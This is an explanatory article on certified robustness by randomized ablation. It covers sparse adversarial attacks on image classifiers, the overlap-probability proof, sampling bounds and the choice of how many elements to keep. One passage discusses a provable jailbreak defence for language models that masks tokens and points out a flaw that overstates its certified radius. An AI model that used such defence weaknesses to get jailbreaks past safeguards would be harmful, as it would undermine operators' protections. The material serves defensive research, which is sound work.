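# Certified robustness from random subsets of an input: how ablation-based classifiers work and how the guarantee depends on how much is kept

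## What does it mean to certify a prediction when a few inputs can be changed?

Randomized ablation classifies an input made of many parts, such as an image or a text, in a way that lets us prove that changing a few parts would not change the answer. It hides most of the input at random, runs an ordinary classifier on what is left, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Researchers first used it on images, where the parts are pixels, and later on text, where the parts are words, and on three-dimensional scans, where the parts are points.

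Certification addresses the problem of *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. An altered picture can look the same as the original to a person. An attacker who has the network can find the alteration mostly automatically, by computing which changes to the pixels push the network's output towards a wrong label. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave the example of a driverless car that does not stop because its network misreads a slightly altered stop sign.

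Any claim about a defence depends on the *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker may do. In much of the literature, the attacker may change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount. In the sparse threat model, the attacker may change only a few elements of the input, but can choose which ones and set each to any value, such as turning a black pixel bright red.

Undefended networks are very vulnerable to such an attacker. Papernot and colleagues could make a network misclassify handwritten digits as a chosen wrong digit 97% of the time by altering about 4% of the input on average, or some 32 pixels in the 784-pixel images of the MNIST digit collection. Two years later, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing a single pixel could push 68% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, into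 at least one wrong class. Attacks have improved since. In the experiments of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), changing 10 of the 1,024 pixels reduces a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.1%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, changing 50 of 50,176 pixels reduces a standard network's accuracy to about 3%.

### Counting the changes

The natural measure of a sparse attack is the *L0 distance*, the number of elements in which two inputs differ. For an original $x$ and an altered version $x'$, each with $d$ elements,

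$$\|x - x'\|_0 = |\{\, i : x_i \neq x'_i \,\}|.$$

Every changed element counts equally, however large the change, so a pixel that changes by one shade of grey counts the same as one that goes from black to white. $\rho$ is the number of elements the attacker changes.

Papers differ in what they count as one change, which makes their results harder to compare. A colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, and an attacker who repaints it usually changes all three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count that as one change, because they don't consider an attacker who can alter one colour but not the others a meaningful threat. Papernot and colleagues count it as three in their attack. Papers on guarantees differ in the same way. A guarantee against 16 changed pixels covers any repainting of those pixels, up to 48 changed numbers,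 while a guarantee against 16 changed channel values covers only five fully repainted pixels. The choice also changes $d$, since an ImageNet picture has 50,176 elements if each pixel is one element and 150,528 if each channel value is.

### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Most defences against adversarial examples are *empirical*. Someone trains a network differently or filters its inputs, then runs the known attacks and reports how many fail. But as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, when one technique fails to find an adversarial example, another might still find one.

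Defences that withstand some attacks have often failed against others. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. In the sparse setting, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* recently tested a network trained against a particular gradient-based attack. The network classifies about 75% of test images correctly when that attack may change 20 pixels, but only 35% when a random search that uses no gradients may change the same number.

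A *certificate* is a proof that the prediction for a given input stays the same under every change within a given limit on the attacker, including changes that no existing attack would find. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise defines certification as a guarantee of a constant prediction within a specified set of perturbations. Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack fools a classifier on some picture by changing 12 pixels, and a certificate covers changes to any 8 pixels or fewer, then the smallest successful attack on that picture changes between 9 and 12 pixels.

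Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate guarantees an unchanged label but not a correct one. A classifier that gives every input the same label would earn a certificate on every input and be useless. A picture that someone has already tampered with can also earn a certificate, which then shows only that a little further tampering will not change the wrong label. The guarantee also applies only to changes within the threat model. A certificate against 8 changed pixels does not cover brightening a whole photograph by one shade, because that changes every pixel.

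There are too many possible alterations to certify a prediction by testing each one. Changing exactly eight pixels of an MNIST digit, with 256 shades of grey to choose from, can produce more than $10^{37}$ different images. A certificate can instead come from an exact analysis of the network's inner workings, but according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), no such method had at that time scaled beyond networks of moderate size.

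### Voting on random fragments

*Randomized smoothing* gets around the difficulty by certifying a majority vote instead of the network itself. It makes many randomized copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the majority label. Cohen and colleagues analysed a version that adds noise to every pixel, and their proof covers changes of limited overall size, measured as straight-line distance. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the altered picture produces nearly the same mixture of noisy copies as the original, and the vote can shift only by a limited amount. The argument depends only on how the network votes, so it works for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify predictions on full-size ImageNet pictures.

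Adding noise works well against an attacker who changes every pixel a little, but not against one who can change a few pixels by any amount, because those changes can be far too large for the noise to mask. A hidden pixel cannot affect the classifier's output whatever its value, and ablation is the form of smoothing that uses this fact. For each copy of the input, it keeps $k$ of the $d$ elements, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a symbol that means "no information". This symbol must differ from every real value, including the value for black. Lee and colleagues instead overwrite pixels with random values.

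The *base classifier* is an ordinary model that labels one ablated copy of the input at a time. The *smoothed classifier* returns the label that the base classifier gives most often over all possible ablated copies. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as fragile as any other network.

Suppose a model classifies pictures of three by three pixels as plus signs or letter Xs, so $d = 9$, and its input is a plus sign. Each ablated copy of the picture keeps $k = 2$ pixels and hides the other seven, which gives 36 copies, one for each possible pair of pixels. If the base classifier labels 32 of them "plus" and 4 of them "X", the smoothed classifier returns "plus". The *vote share* of the winning label, written $p_A$, is 32/36, or about 0.89, and the share of the runner-up, $p_B$, is 4/36, or about 0.11.

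If an attacker repaints one pixel, the change is visible in 8 of the 36 copies. The other 28 copies stay the same, and so do their labels. At worst, all 8 votes switch from "plus" to "X", which makes the score 24 to 12, and "plus" still wins. An attacker who repaints two pixels can affect 15 copies. The score could then be 17 to 19, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed. The *certified radius* of this picture, the largest number of changed elements for which the prediction provably stays the same, is therefore 1.

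A two-pixel attack might still fail, because the base classifier might still classify most of those 15 copies correctly. The vote count just does not rule out a successful attack. Real pictures have far too many possible copies to run them all, so in practice we use a random sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of with certainty.

### Scoring a whole test set

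A certified radius applies to a single picture. To grade a classifier, researchers use its *certified accuracy at $\rho$*, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $\rho$. An attacker who can make at most $\rho$ changes to each picture cannot push the classifier's accuracy below this share, apart from a small chance of error from sampling.

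Suppose the plus sign is in a test set of five such pictures. The classifier gets two of them wrong, and the three it gets right have certified radii of 1, 2 and 2. The certified accuracy is then 60% at $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1$, 40% at $\rho = 2$, and zero at any larger $\rho$. The *median certified radius* is the largest $\rho$ at which the certified accuracy is at least one half, which is 1 here.

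The two misclassified pictures lower that figure; the median over the three correct ones alone would be 2. The convention of counting mistakes in the median comes from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), which treats a misclassified picture as having a radius of minus infinity and calls the result "median certified robustness". The convention makes a large difference on hard datasets. With 1,000 pixels kept per ImageNet picture, the paper's classifier was right on 61% of the test pictures. The median certified radius was 16 pixels over all the test pictures and 33 over the correctly classified ones. A low median can therefore mean that a classifier is often wrong or that it is easy to attack.

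### Where the method came from

The idea of hiding pixels as a defence preceded the proof by only months. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) observed that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network might manage without most of them. A CIFAR-10 network that scored 93.9% on whole images reached 81.1% when trained and tested on images with 90% of the values dropped at random, and 83.0% when the drop rate varied during training. They also noted that some physical attacks fit the sparse threat model, such as stickers on traffic signs and eyeglasses that fool face recognition.

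At test time they averaged the network's output over 10 random subsamples of each image and rejected the image if the average was too uncertain. They then attacked the system with a standard gradient method that could alter up to 3% of the pixels. At high drop rates, accuracy under attack matched accuracy on clean images. This result is striking, but it is empirical and doesn't show how the system would perform against a better attack. They attributed part of the protection to the attacker not knowing which pixels the defence would drop.

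Levine and Feizi supplied the proof later the same year. They trained the base classifier on ablated images much as Hosseini and colleagues had, but took a vote among its labels for the ablated copies of an image and limited how far an attacker could move that vote. A copy that contains none of the changed pixels is the same before and after the attack, so the limit comes from counting the copies that contain at least one. The guarantee does not rely on secrecy, because the vote is over all possible choices of pixels and there is no single choice to conceal. On MNIST, with 45 of the 784 pixels kept in each copy, their smoothed classifier labelled 96.7% of the test digits correctly, and for more than half of the digits they could certify the label against any change to any 8 pixels.

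## How does counting subsets limit what an attacker can do?

For the picture of a plus sign, counting the copies that showed a repainted pixel was enough. The same count works for any input and any base classifier. An example with six elements has few enough copies to list them all.

Number the elements 1 to 6 and let each ablated copy show two of them, so $d = 6$ and $k = 2$. Writing 12 for the copy that shows elements 1 and 2, there are 15 copies:

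12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 23, 24, 25, 26, 34, 35, 36, 45, 46, 56.

Suppose the base classifier labels copies 12 and 34 as B and the other 13 as A. The smoothed classifier returns A.

An attacker who changes element 5 affects five copies (15, 25, 35, 45 and 56), all of which were votes for A. The other ten copies keep their labels. Even if all five votes switch to B, A still wins 8 to 7.

Changing both 5 and 6 affects nine copies, because each element appears in five and copy 56 contains both. The six unaffected copies are the pairs made from elements 1 to 4, and two of those, 12 and 34, were already votes for B. That leaves A with only 4 guaranteed votes, so it could lose 4 to 11.

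An attacker who changed elements 1 and 3 would also affect nine copies, but these would include both votes for B, so A would keep at least six votes. A certificate has to cover the attacker's best choice, so it counts every affected copy as a lost vote for A. On that assumption, this input could not be certified against two changes even if all 15 copies voted for A, because only six would be unaffected, which is less than half.

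### A bound on every vote share

Levine and Feizi proved the general version. Let $T$ be a random set of $k$ positions, with every set of that size equally likely, and let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier returns label $i$ when it sees only the positions of $x$ in $T$. If $x$ and $x'$ differ in at most $\rho$ elements, then for every label $i$

$$|p_i(x') - p_i(x)| \le \Delta(\rho), \qquad \Delta(\rho) = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

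$\Delta(\rho)$ is the *overlap probability*, the chance that a random subset of $k$ elements contains at least one of the $\rho$ changed ones. In the example it is 5/15 for one change and 9/15 for two.

To prove the bound, call the set of changed positions $D$, and split each vote share according to whether $T$ contains any of them:

$$p_i(x) = \Pr(\text{label } i \text{ and } T \text{ misses } D) + \Pr(\text{label } i \text{ and } T \text{ hits } D).$$

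The vote share $p_i(x')$ splits in the same way. When $T$ misses $D$, the two inputs agree at every visible position, so their ablated copies are identical and get the same label. The first term is therefore the same for $x$ and $x'$, and it cancels when we subtract one vote share from the other:

$$p_i(x') - p_i(x) = \Pr(\text{label } i \text{ on } x' \text{ and } T \text{ hits } D) - \Pr(\text{label } i \text{ on } x \text{ and } T \text{ hits } D).$$

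Both terms on the right lie between zero and the probability that $T$ hits $D$, so they differ by at most that probability.

There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible subsets. A subset that misses $D$ must take all $k$ of its elements from the $d - |D|$ unchanged ones, so $\binom{d-|D|}{k}$ subsets miss it. The probability of a hit is therefore $1 - \binom{d-|D|}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$. If the attacker changes fewer than $\rho$ elements, more subsets miss $D$, so $\Delta(\rho)$ is still an upper bound on this probability.

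This argument holds for any network and any new values of the changed elements. $\Delta(\rho)$ depends only on $d$, $k$ and $\rho$, so we can calculate it before training a network.

The argument requires that hidden elements have no influence on the label. Overwriting a pixel ensures this for an image. It is harder to ensure in a language model, which processes text as word pieces called *tokens*. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a token by preventing the model from attending to it, and their proof assumes that this removes all of the token's influence on the output. They always leave the system's instructions visible. This does not weaken the bound, because their attacker cannot alter those instructions and $d$ counts only tokens that the attacker could change.

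The choice of positions also must not depend on the input. If a defence always kept the brightest pixels, for example, an attacker could brighten one pixel so that another was no longer kept. Copies that did not contain the altered pixel could then change too, and the first term would no longer cancel.

### Two conditions for a certificate

The bound becomes a certificate once we know how large a lead the winning label has. Suppose A wins on the original input with vote share $p_A$. After the attack its share is at least $p_A - \Delta(\rho)$, so it still has an absolute majority if

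$$p_A - \Delta(\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A label can also win without a majority. Every other label starts with at most the runner-up's share $p_B$, and the attack can raise it to at most $p_B + \Delta(\rho)$. A therefore stays ahead of all of them if $p_A - \Delta(\rho) > p_B + \Delta(\rho)$, or equivalently

$$p_A - p_B > 2\Delta(\rho).$$

The factor of two is there because a vote that switches from A to B both lowers A's total and raises B's.

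The two conditions are the same when there are only two labels, because $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and also when there are more labels but the runner-up has all the votes that A does not. Otherwise the margin condition is easier to meet. In the example with 15 copies, suppose that 12 votes go to A and the other three go to three different labels. One changed element could leave A with 12 - 5 = 7 votes, which is not a majority, so the majority condition fails. But no other label could have more than 1 + 5 = 6 votes, so A would still win and the margin condition certifies the prediction.

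Levine and Feizi still used the majority condition in their experiments. In practice, the vote shares are estimates from a sample, and the margin condition requires reliable bounds on every label's share at once. When there are many labels, this can lose more precision than the margin condition gains.

The one half in the majority condition comes from the voting rule, and other rules give other thresholds. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that flag a prompt as harmful when their average score over masked copies reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$. The score must stay at or above $\tau$ after an attack, so the condition becomes $p_A - \Delta(\rho) \ge \tau$. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on certifying malware detectors, describes Levine and Feizi's certificate as provably tight, meaning that no proof can give a stronger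 guarantee without more information about the classifier.

A small error in these conditions can make a certificate invalid. In their proof, Cheng and colleagues derive the margin condition above, which requires a margin of $2\Delta = 2 - 2P$, where $P$ is the probability that a subset misses every changed token. But the theorem and the algorithm in their paper both use $1 - 2P$, which is smaller by 1.

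In the 15-copy example, $P$ is 2/3 for one change, so the printed condition would certify an 8-to-7 win for A. But an attacker who changed an element that appeared only in copies that voted for A could make A lose 3 to 12. The error matters at the paper's recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens. One changed token then appears in 70% of the copies, so the correct condition cannot certify even a single change, but the paper reports an average certified radius of more than 14 tokens.

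### Eight pixels of a handwritten digit

Levine and Feizi's best MNIST classifier saw 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy. We can find the overlap probability by considering the changed pixels one at a time. A copy hides 739 pixels, so it hides the first changed pixel with probability 739/784. If it does, 738 of the remaining 783 pixels are hidden, so the second changed pixel is hidden with probability 738/783, and so on. For eight changed pixels,

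$$\Delta(8) = 1 - \frac{739}{784}\cdot\frac{738}{783}\cdots\frac{732}{777} \approx 1 - 0.622 = 0.378.$$

Eight pixels are about 1% of the picture, yet at least one of them is visible in 38% of the copies. The majority condition therefore requires the network to give the same label to more than 87.8% of the copies, though it sees less than 6% of the digit in each one.

Adding up the chances for each changed pixel gives a quick estimate. Each one is visible in 45/784, or 5.7%, of the copies, so the total for eight is 46%. This is always a safe overestimate, because it counts a copy twice if it shows two of the changed pixels. Using it here would raise the required vote share considerably, from 0.878 to 0.959.

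The table gives the exact values for other numbers of changed pixels, with $d = 784$ and $k = 45$.

| Changed pixels $\rho$ | Overlap probability $\Delta(\rho)$ | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 9 | 0.414 | 0.914 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | no share is enough |

We can use these values to work backwards from a certified radius to a vote share. Levine and Feizi's median certified radius was 8 pixels, so they could establish a vote share above 87.8% for the correct label on at least half of the test digits, and above 91.4% on fewer than half.

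The count does not depend on where the changed pixels are. Eight pixels scattered over the digit appear in the same number of copies as eight in a row. This makes the certificate weak against stickers and other compact patches, as *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) points out. A patch of three by three pixels counts as nine changes, so it requires a vote share above 0.914. A patch of four by four counts as 16 changes, which show up in about 62% of the copies, so no vote share is enough.

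### Hiding each element independently

Instead of keeping exactly $k$ elements, a defence can decide separately for each element whether to hide it, and hide it with probability $q$. The number of visible elements then varies from copy to copy. The proof carries over unchanged up to its last step, because it never used the size of $T$ before that. All $\rho$ changed elements are hidden with probability $q^\rho$, so the overlap probability is

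$$\Delta(\rho) = 1 - q^\rho.$$

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) proved this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker can rewrite all the features of a few nodes. Chen and colleagues obtained the same formula for masked tokens.

The formula assumes that every element is hidden with the same probability $q$. If a defence hides some elements less often than others, a worst-case attacker targets those. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) gives the bound for this case, which replaces $q^\rho$ with the product of the $\rho$ smallest hiding probabilities.

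To compare the two schemes fairly, set $q = 1 - k/d$, so that both keep $k$ elements on average. With a fixed $k$, the probability that all the changed elements are hidden is

$$\frac{d-k}{d}\cdot\frac{d-k-1}{d-1}\cdots\frac{d-k-\rho+1}{d-\rho+1}.$$

The first factor equals $q$. Every later factor is smaller than $q$, because subtracting the same number from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes it smaller. The product is therefore less than $q^\rho$ whenever $\rho$ is at least 2, so the overlap probability is slightly higher with a fixed $k$ than when each element is hidden independently. With a fixed $k$, a copy has only $d - k$ hidden places, and each changed element that occupies one leaves fewer for the others.

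For two changes in the six-element example, the overlap probability is 0.600 with a fixed $k$ and 0.556 with independent hiding. The gap nearly disappears for larger inputs. The two values are 0.378 and 0.377 for eight changed pixels on MNIST, and both are 0.275 for an ImageNet picture with 1,000 of its 50,176 pixels kept and 16 changed.

The choice between hiding each node independently and keeping a fixed number could matter for small inputs. Scholten and colleagues work with graphs in which only a handful of nodes may affect a prediction. They give the example of ten nodes with one kept on average. If every copy gets the same label, independent hiding certifies the prediction against up to six changed nodes, while keeping exactly one node certifies it against up to four.

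That comparison assumes the same vote share under both schemes, which is not always realistic. With ten elements and $q = 0.9$, about 35% of the copies hide everything. In a graph, such a copy still shows the links between the nodes. But if the input were an image of ten pixels, the copy would be blank, and the base classifier would have to give it the same label for every image. A certificate for six changes needs a vote share above 0.969, so only images with the label given to blank copies could get one. Any other label could have a vote share of at most 0.651, so the majority condition would certify no more than one change. Keeping exactly one pixel produces no blank copies, so an image with any label could in principle be certified against four changes.

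## How is a certificate computed for a real image?

We could list every ablated copy of the three-by-three plus sign and count the votes exactly. An MNIST digit with 45 of its 784 pixels kept has about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ablated copies, so we have to estimate the vote from a random sample, and the certificate has to allow for sampling error. Suppose we want to certify an image of a 7 with Levine and Feizi's best MNIST classifier.

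### Representing a hidden pixel

A greyscale pixel normally enters a network as one number $s$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), which leaves no value free to mean "hidden". Levine and Feizi instead use two numbers per pixel, $(s, 1-s)$. White becomes (1, 0), black becomes (0, 1) and mid-grey becomes (0.5, 0.5), while a hidden pixel is (0, 0). The two numbers add up to one for every real shade, so no shade has the same encoding as a hidden pixel. The same rule gives a colour pixel six numbers instead of three. Only the network's first layer has to change, to accept twice as many channels.

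Painting every hidden pixel with the average shade of the training images is simpler and works almost as well. On MNIST, it lowered Levine and Feizi's accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certified radius from 8 to 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.7% and the median radius stayed at 7. They attribute this to how few real pixels have exactly the average shade. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so the network can still recognise a dark grey one as hidden.

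The guarantee holds with either encoding, because both erase the hidden pixel's value. The choice only affects how many copies the network labels correctly.

### Training on ablated images

A network that mislabels most ablated copies will produce few useful certificates, and an ordinary network is not trained on images with 94% of their pixels missing. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of a similar mismatch, using copies with Gaussian noise instead of hidden pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained on normal images produced a certifiable majority for the correct label on 8.4% of test images. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%.

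Levine and Feizi therefore train the base classifier on ablated images, with the same $k$ as in the vote, so that it learns from the kind of image it will label. They draw a new random set of pixels for each small batch of training images and, to save time, use that set for every image in the batch.

On CIFAR-10, with 75 of 1,024 pixels kept, the base classifier labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. It had evidently memorised the training images well enough to classify them from 7% of their pixels. The researchers had not expected it to overfit, because it is never trained on a whole image and probably never on the same ablated copy twice. A larger network did not make the overfitting worse, and its test accuracy was slightly higher, at 75.2%.

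The votes on the test image itself determine the radius, so overfitting does not invalidate any certificate. However, overfitting suggests that better training could produce larger radii from the same proof.

### Sampling the votes

To certify the 7, Levine and Feizi's procedure, which they took from Cohen and colleagues, draws two separate samples of ablated copies. The first sample, of 1,000 copies, is used only to pick the label to certify. The second, of 10,000 new copies, is used to measure that label's vote share. If the same votes were used for both steps, a label that received extra votes by chance would be more likely to be picked, and its measured share would tend to be too high.

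Suppose the first sample picks "7", and 9,170 of the 10,000 copies in the second sample also get that label. The observed share is 0.917, but the true share $p_A$ could be lower. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* gives a value that is safe to use instead. If $n_A$ of $n$ copies vote for A, the bound is

$$\underline{p_A} = B(\alpha;\; n_A,\; n - n_A + 1),$$

where $B(\alpha; a, b)$ is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $\alpha$. If the true share were any lower than $\underline{p_A}$, a count of $n_A$ or more would have a probability below $\alpha$. The number $\alpha$ is the failure probability that we are willing to accept, and Levine and Feizi set it to 0.05. This formula is still in common use: *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it, again with two separate samples, to certify perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising copies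 of an image.

For the 7, the bound is 0.912. If it were 0.5 or less, the procedure would *abstain*, meaning that it would return no certificate. Otherwise it looks for the largest $\rho$ that satisfies

$$\underline{p_A} - \Delta(\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Since $\Delta(\rho)$ grows with $\rho$, we can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until the condition fails, or use a binary search. Certifying eight changed pixels requires a share above 0.878, and certifying nine requires one above 0.914. The observed share of 0.917 would have been enough for nine, but the allowance for sampling error brings it below 0.914, so the certified radius is 8.

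Now suppose that all 10,000 copies had voted for "7". A true share of $p$ produces 10,000 such votes in a row with probability $p^{10{,}000}$, which equals 0.05 when

$$p = 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.9997.$$

A sample of this size cannot establish a higher share at this confidence level. This limits Gaussian smoothing, where the certified radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1, but it hardly matters for ablation. A share just above 0.980 is enough to certify 11 changed pixels, the most this classifier can certify for any image, and 151 unanimous votes would establish that share.

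### Bounding every label at once

This procedure uses the majority condition. To use the margin condition, we also need an upper bound on the runner-up's share $p_B$. The bound $1 - \underline{p_A}$ is easy to compute, but it reduces the margin condition to the majority condition.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced a method called SimuEM that bounds every label's share from the same sample. (The k in the title is a number of labels, not of pixels.) With $c$ possible labels, it uses

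$$\underline{p_A} = B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{c};\; n_A,\; n-n_A+1\right), \qquad \overline{p_i} = B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{c};\; n_i+1,\; n-n_i\right) \text{ for every other label } i.$$

Each bound fails with probability at most $\alpha/c$, so the probability that any of the $c$ bounds fails is at most $\alpha$.

The method helps when the votes against the winner are spread over several labels, because the margin condition is then easier to meet than the majority condition.

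In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested SimuEM on randomized ablation, with 100,000 copies per image and $\alpha = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, SimuEM raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% at one changed pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% at five. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from using its votes better.

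Certified accuracy at one pixel also rose on ImageNet, from 60.2% to 63.4%, although each of its 1,000 labels gets only a thousandth of $\alpha$. Dividing $\alpha$ this way loosens the bounds only slightly because there are so many copies. For a label with 60% of the votes, the lower bound falls from about 0.595 to 0.593.

### What the failure probability covers

A certificate from sampling is wrong if the lower bound exceeds the true vote share by enough to certify at least one more pixel than the true share supports. The probability that sampling produces such an error is at most $\alpha$ for each image separately. If we certified all 10,000 MNIST test digits at $\alpha = 0.05$, the expected number of wrong certificates could in principle be as high as 500. It is probably much lower, because most overestimates are too small to add a pixel.

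A stricter $\alpha$ has little effect on the certified radius if the sample is large. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100,000 copies, and the median certified radii did not change.

The certificate describes the ideal vote over all possible copies, but a deployed classifier must estimate the winner from a finite sample of copies for each image. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the counts of the two leading labels and abstains if they are too close. The probability that it returns a label other than the ideal winner is again at most $\alpha$. Levine and Feizi's classifier abstained on 0.45% of unaltered MNIST digits, which they counted as errors.

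An attacker might be able to force more abstentions without exceeding the certified radius. Suppose a digit has a true vote share just above 0.878. Changing eight pixels could reduce this to just over one half. The correct label would still win the ideal vote, but the vote among 10,000 sampled copies would usually be so close that the classifier would abstain. An operator who cannot tolerate abstentions could require a lead of a few percentage points after the attack, which would make some certified radii smaller.

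### The cost of so many votes

Almost all the computing time goes into running the base classifier, which runs 11,000 times per image in Levine and Feizi's experiments and 100,000 times in the SimuEM tests. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at the ImageNet rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. These timings are for Gaussian noise, but an ablated copy takes about as long to classify as a noisy one.

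Certification is much slower on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, Lin and colleagues needed more than 11 minutes to certify each CIFAR-10 image, even with a compact network. Predicting without certifying takes far less computation, because a hundred copies may be enough to identify the winning class.

We can also often certify with fewer copies. The table shows the results we would get for our digit at $\alpha = 0.05$ if the observed vote share stayed at about 0.917.

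| Copies in second sample | Votes for "7" | Lower bound on vote share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 0.860 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 917 | 0.901 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 9,170 | 0.912 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 91,700 | 0.916 | 9 |

A thousand times more computation adds two pixels to the certificate. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for Gaussian noise in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. They show that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss of certified radius. They wanted to certify models that write text about images, for which tens of thousands of runs per input would be impractical.

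Another way to save work is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. A few hundred votes may be enough to decide whether a picture is robust to five changed pixels. But we cannot recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stop when it is high enough, because each check adds another chance of a false certificate. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with *confidence sequences*, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. One version checks only after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... votes and allows the $j$-th check a failure probability of $\alpha/(j(j+1))$. These allowances add up to at most $\alpha$ however long the sampling continues.

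In one CIFAR-10 test with Gaussian noise, Voráček's best method needed about 530 samples on average to decide whether an image was robust at a given radius, while an earlier adaptive method needed about 1,980. Lin and colleagues later timed Voráček's method at 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 seconds for a fixed 100,000 samples, with nearly the same certified accuracy. The method changes only the statistics, so it works for ablation without modification. It is probably the best of the recent shortcuts because it keeps the full guarantee for each image.

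Two methods from 2026 for Gaussian noise save more time but weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network, a *surrogate*, to predict the vote share from the original image in a single pass. They compare its predictions with sampled bounds on a separate set of images and subtract a safety margin from all later predictions. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 images the method has saved more computation than the training used. But the margin is proved sufficient only for most images from the same source as the separate set, not for each particular image. An attacked image does not come from that source, so the surrogate is not guaranteed to give it the same label as the real vote.

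Lin and colleagues replace the real votes with draws from an approximation of the network's output, which reduces the time per CIFAR-10 image to 0.7 seconds. They then apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to these draws, so the bound covers the error from sampling the approximation but not the difference between the approximation and the network's real votes.

Their results suggest this difference is large. For networks trained without noise, their method reports certificates for the correct label on 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Real sampling at the same noise level found a certifiable majority for the correct label on only 8.4%. If the real votes supported the other certificates, sampling 100,000 noisy copies should have been enough to show it.

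Some defences vote over a small fixed set of ablations instead of sampling them. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes one that is up to 3,000 times faster than randomized ablation.

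## How does the number of inputs kept affect the certificate?

The builder of an ablation classifier must choose $k$, the number of elements each copy keeps, before training it. A larger $k$ helps the base classifier label more copies correctly, because each copy contains more of the input. It also helps the attacker, because each changed element appears in more copies. If each copy keeps 20 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, eight changed pixels affect 19% of the copies. If each copy keeps 100, they affect 67%, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the label.

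Raising $k$ therefore raises both $p_A$ and $\Delta(\rho)$ in the majority condition, $p_A - \Delta(\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. The certified radius grows only while the vote share $p_A$ rises fast enough to offset the increase in the overlap probability $\Delta(\rho)$.

### Why the radius rises and then falls

A simple approximation makes the trade-off visible. If $k$ is small compared with $d$, a copy hides any one changed element with probability of about $1 - k/d$. It hides all $\rho$ of them with probability of about $(1 - k/d)^\rho$, which is close to $e^{-k\rho/d}$. So

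$$\Delta(\rho) \approx 1 - e^{-k\rho/d}.$$

With this in place of $\Delta(\rho)$, the majority condition becomes $e^{-k\rho/d} > 1.5 - p_A$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\rho < \frac{d}{k}\,\ln\frac{1}{1.5 - p_A}.$$

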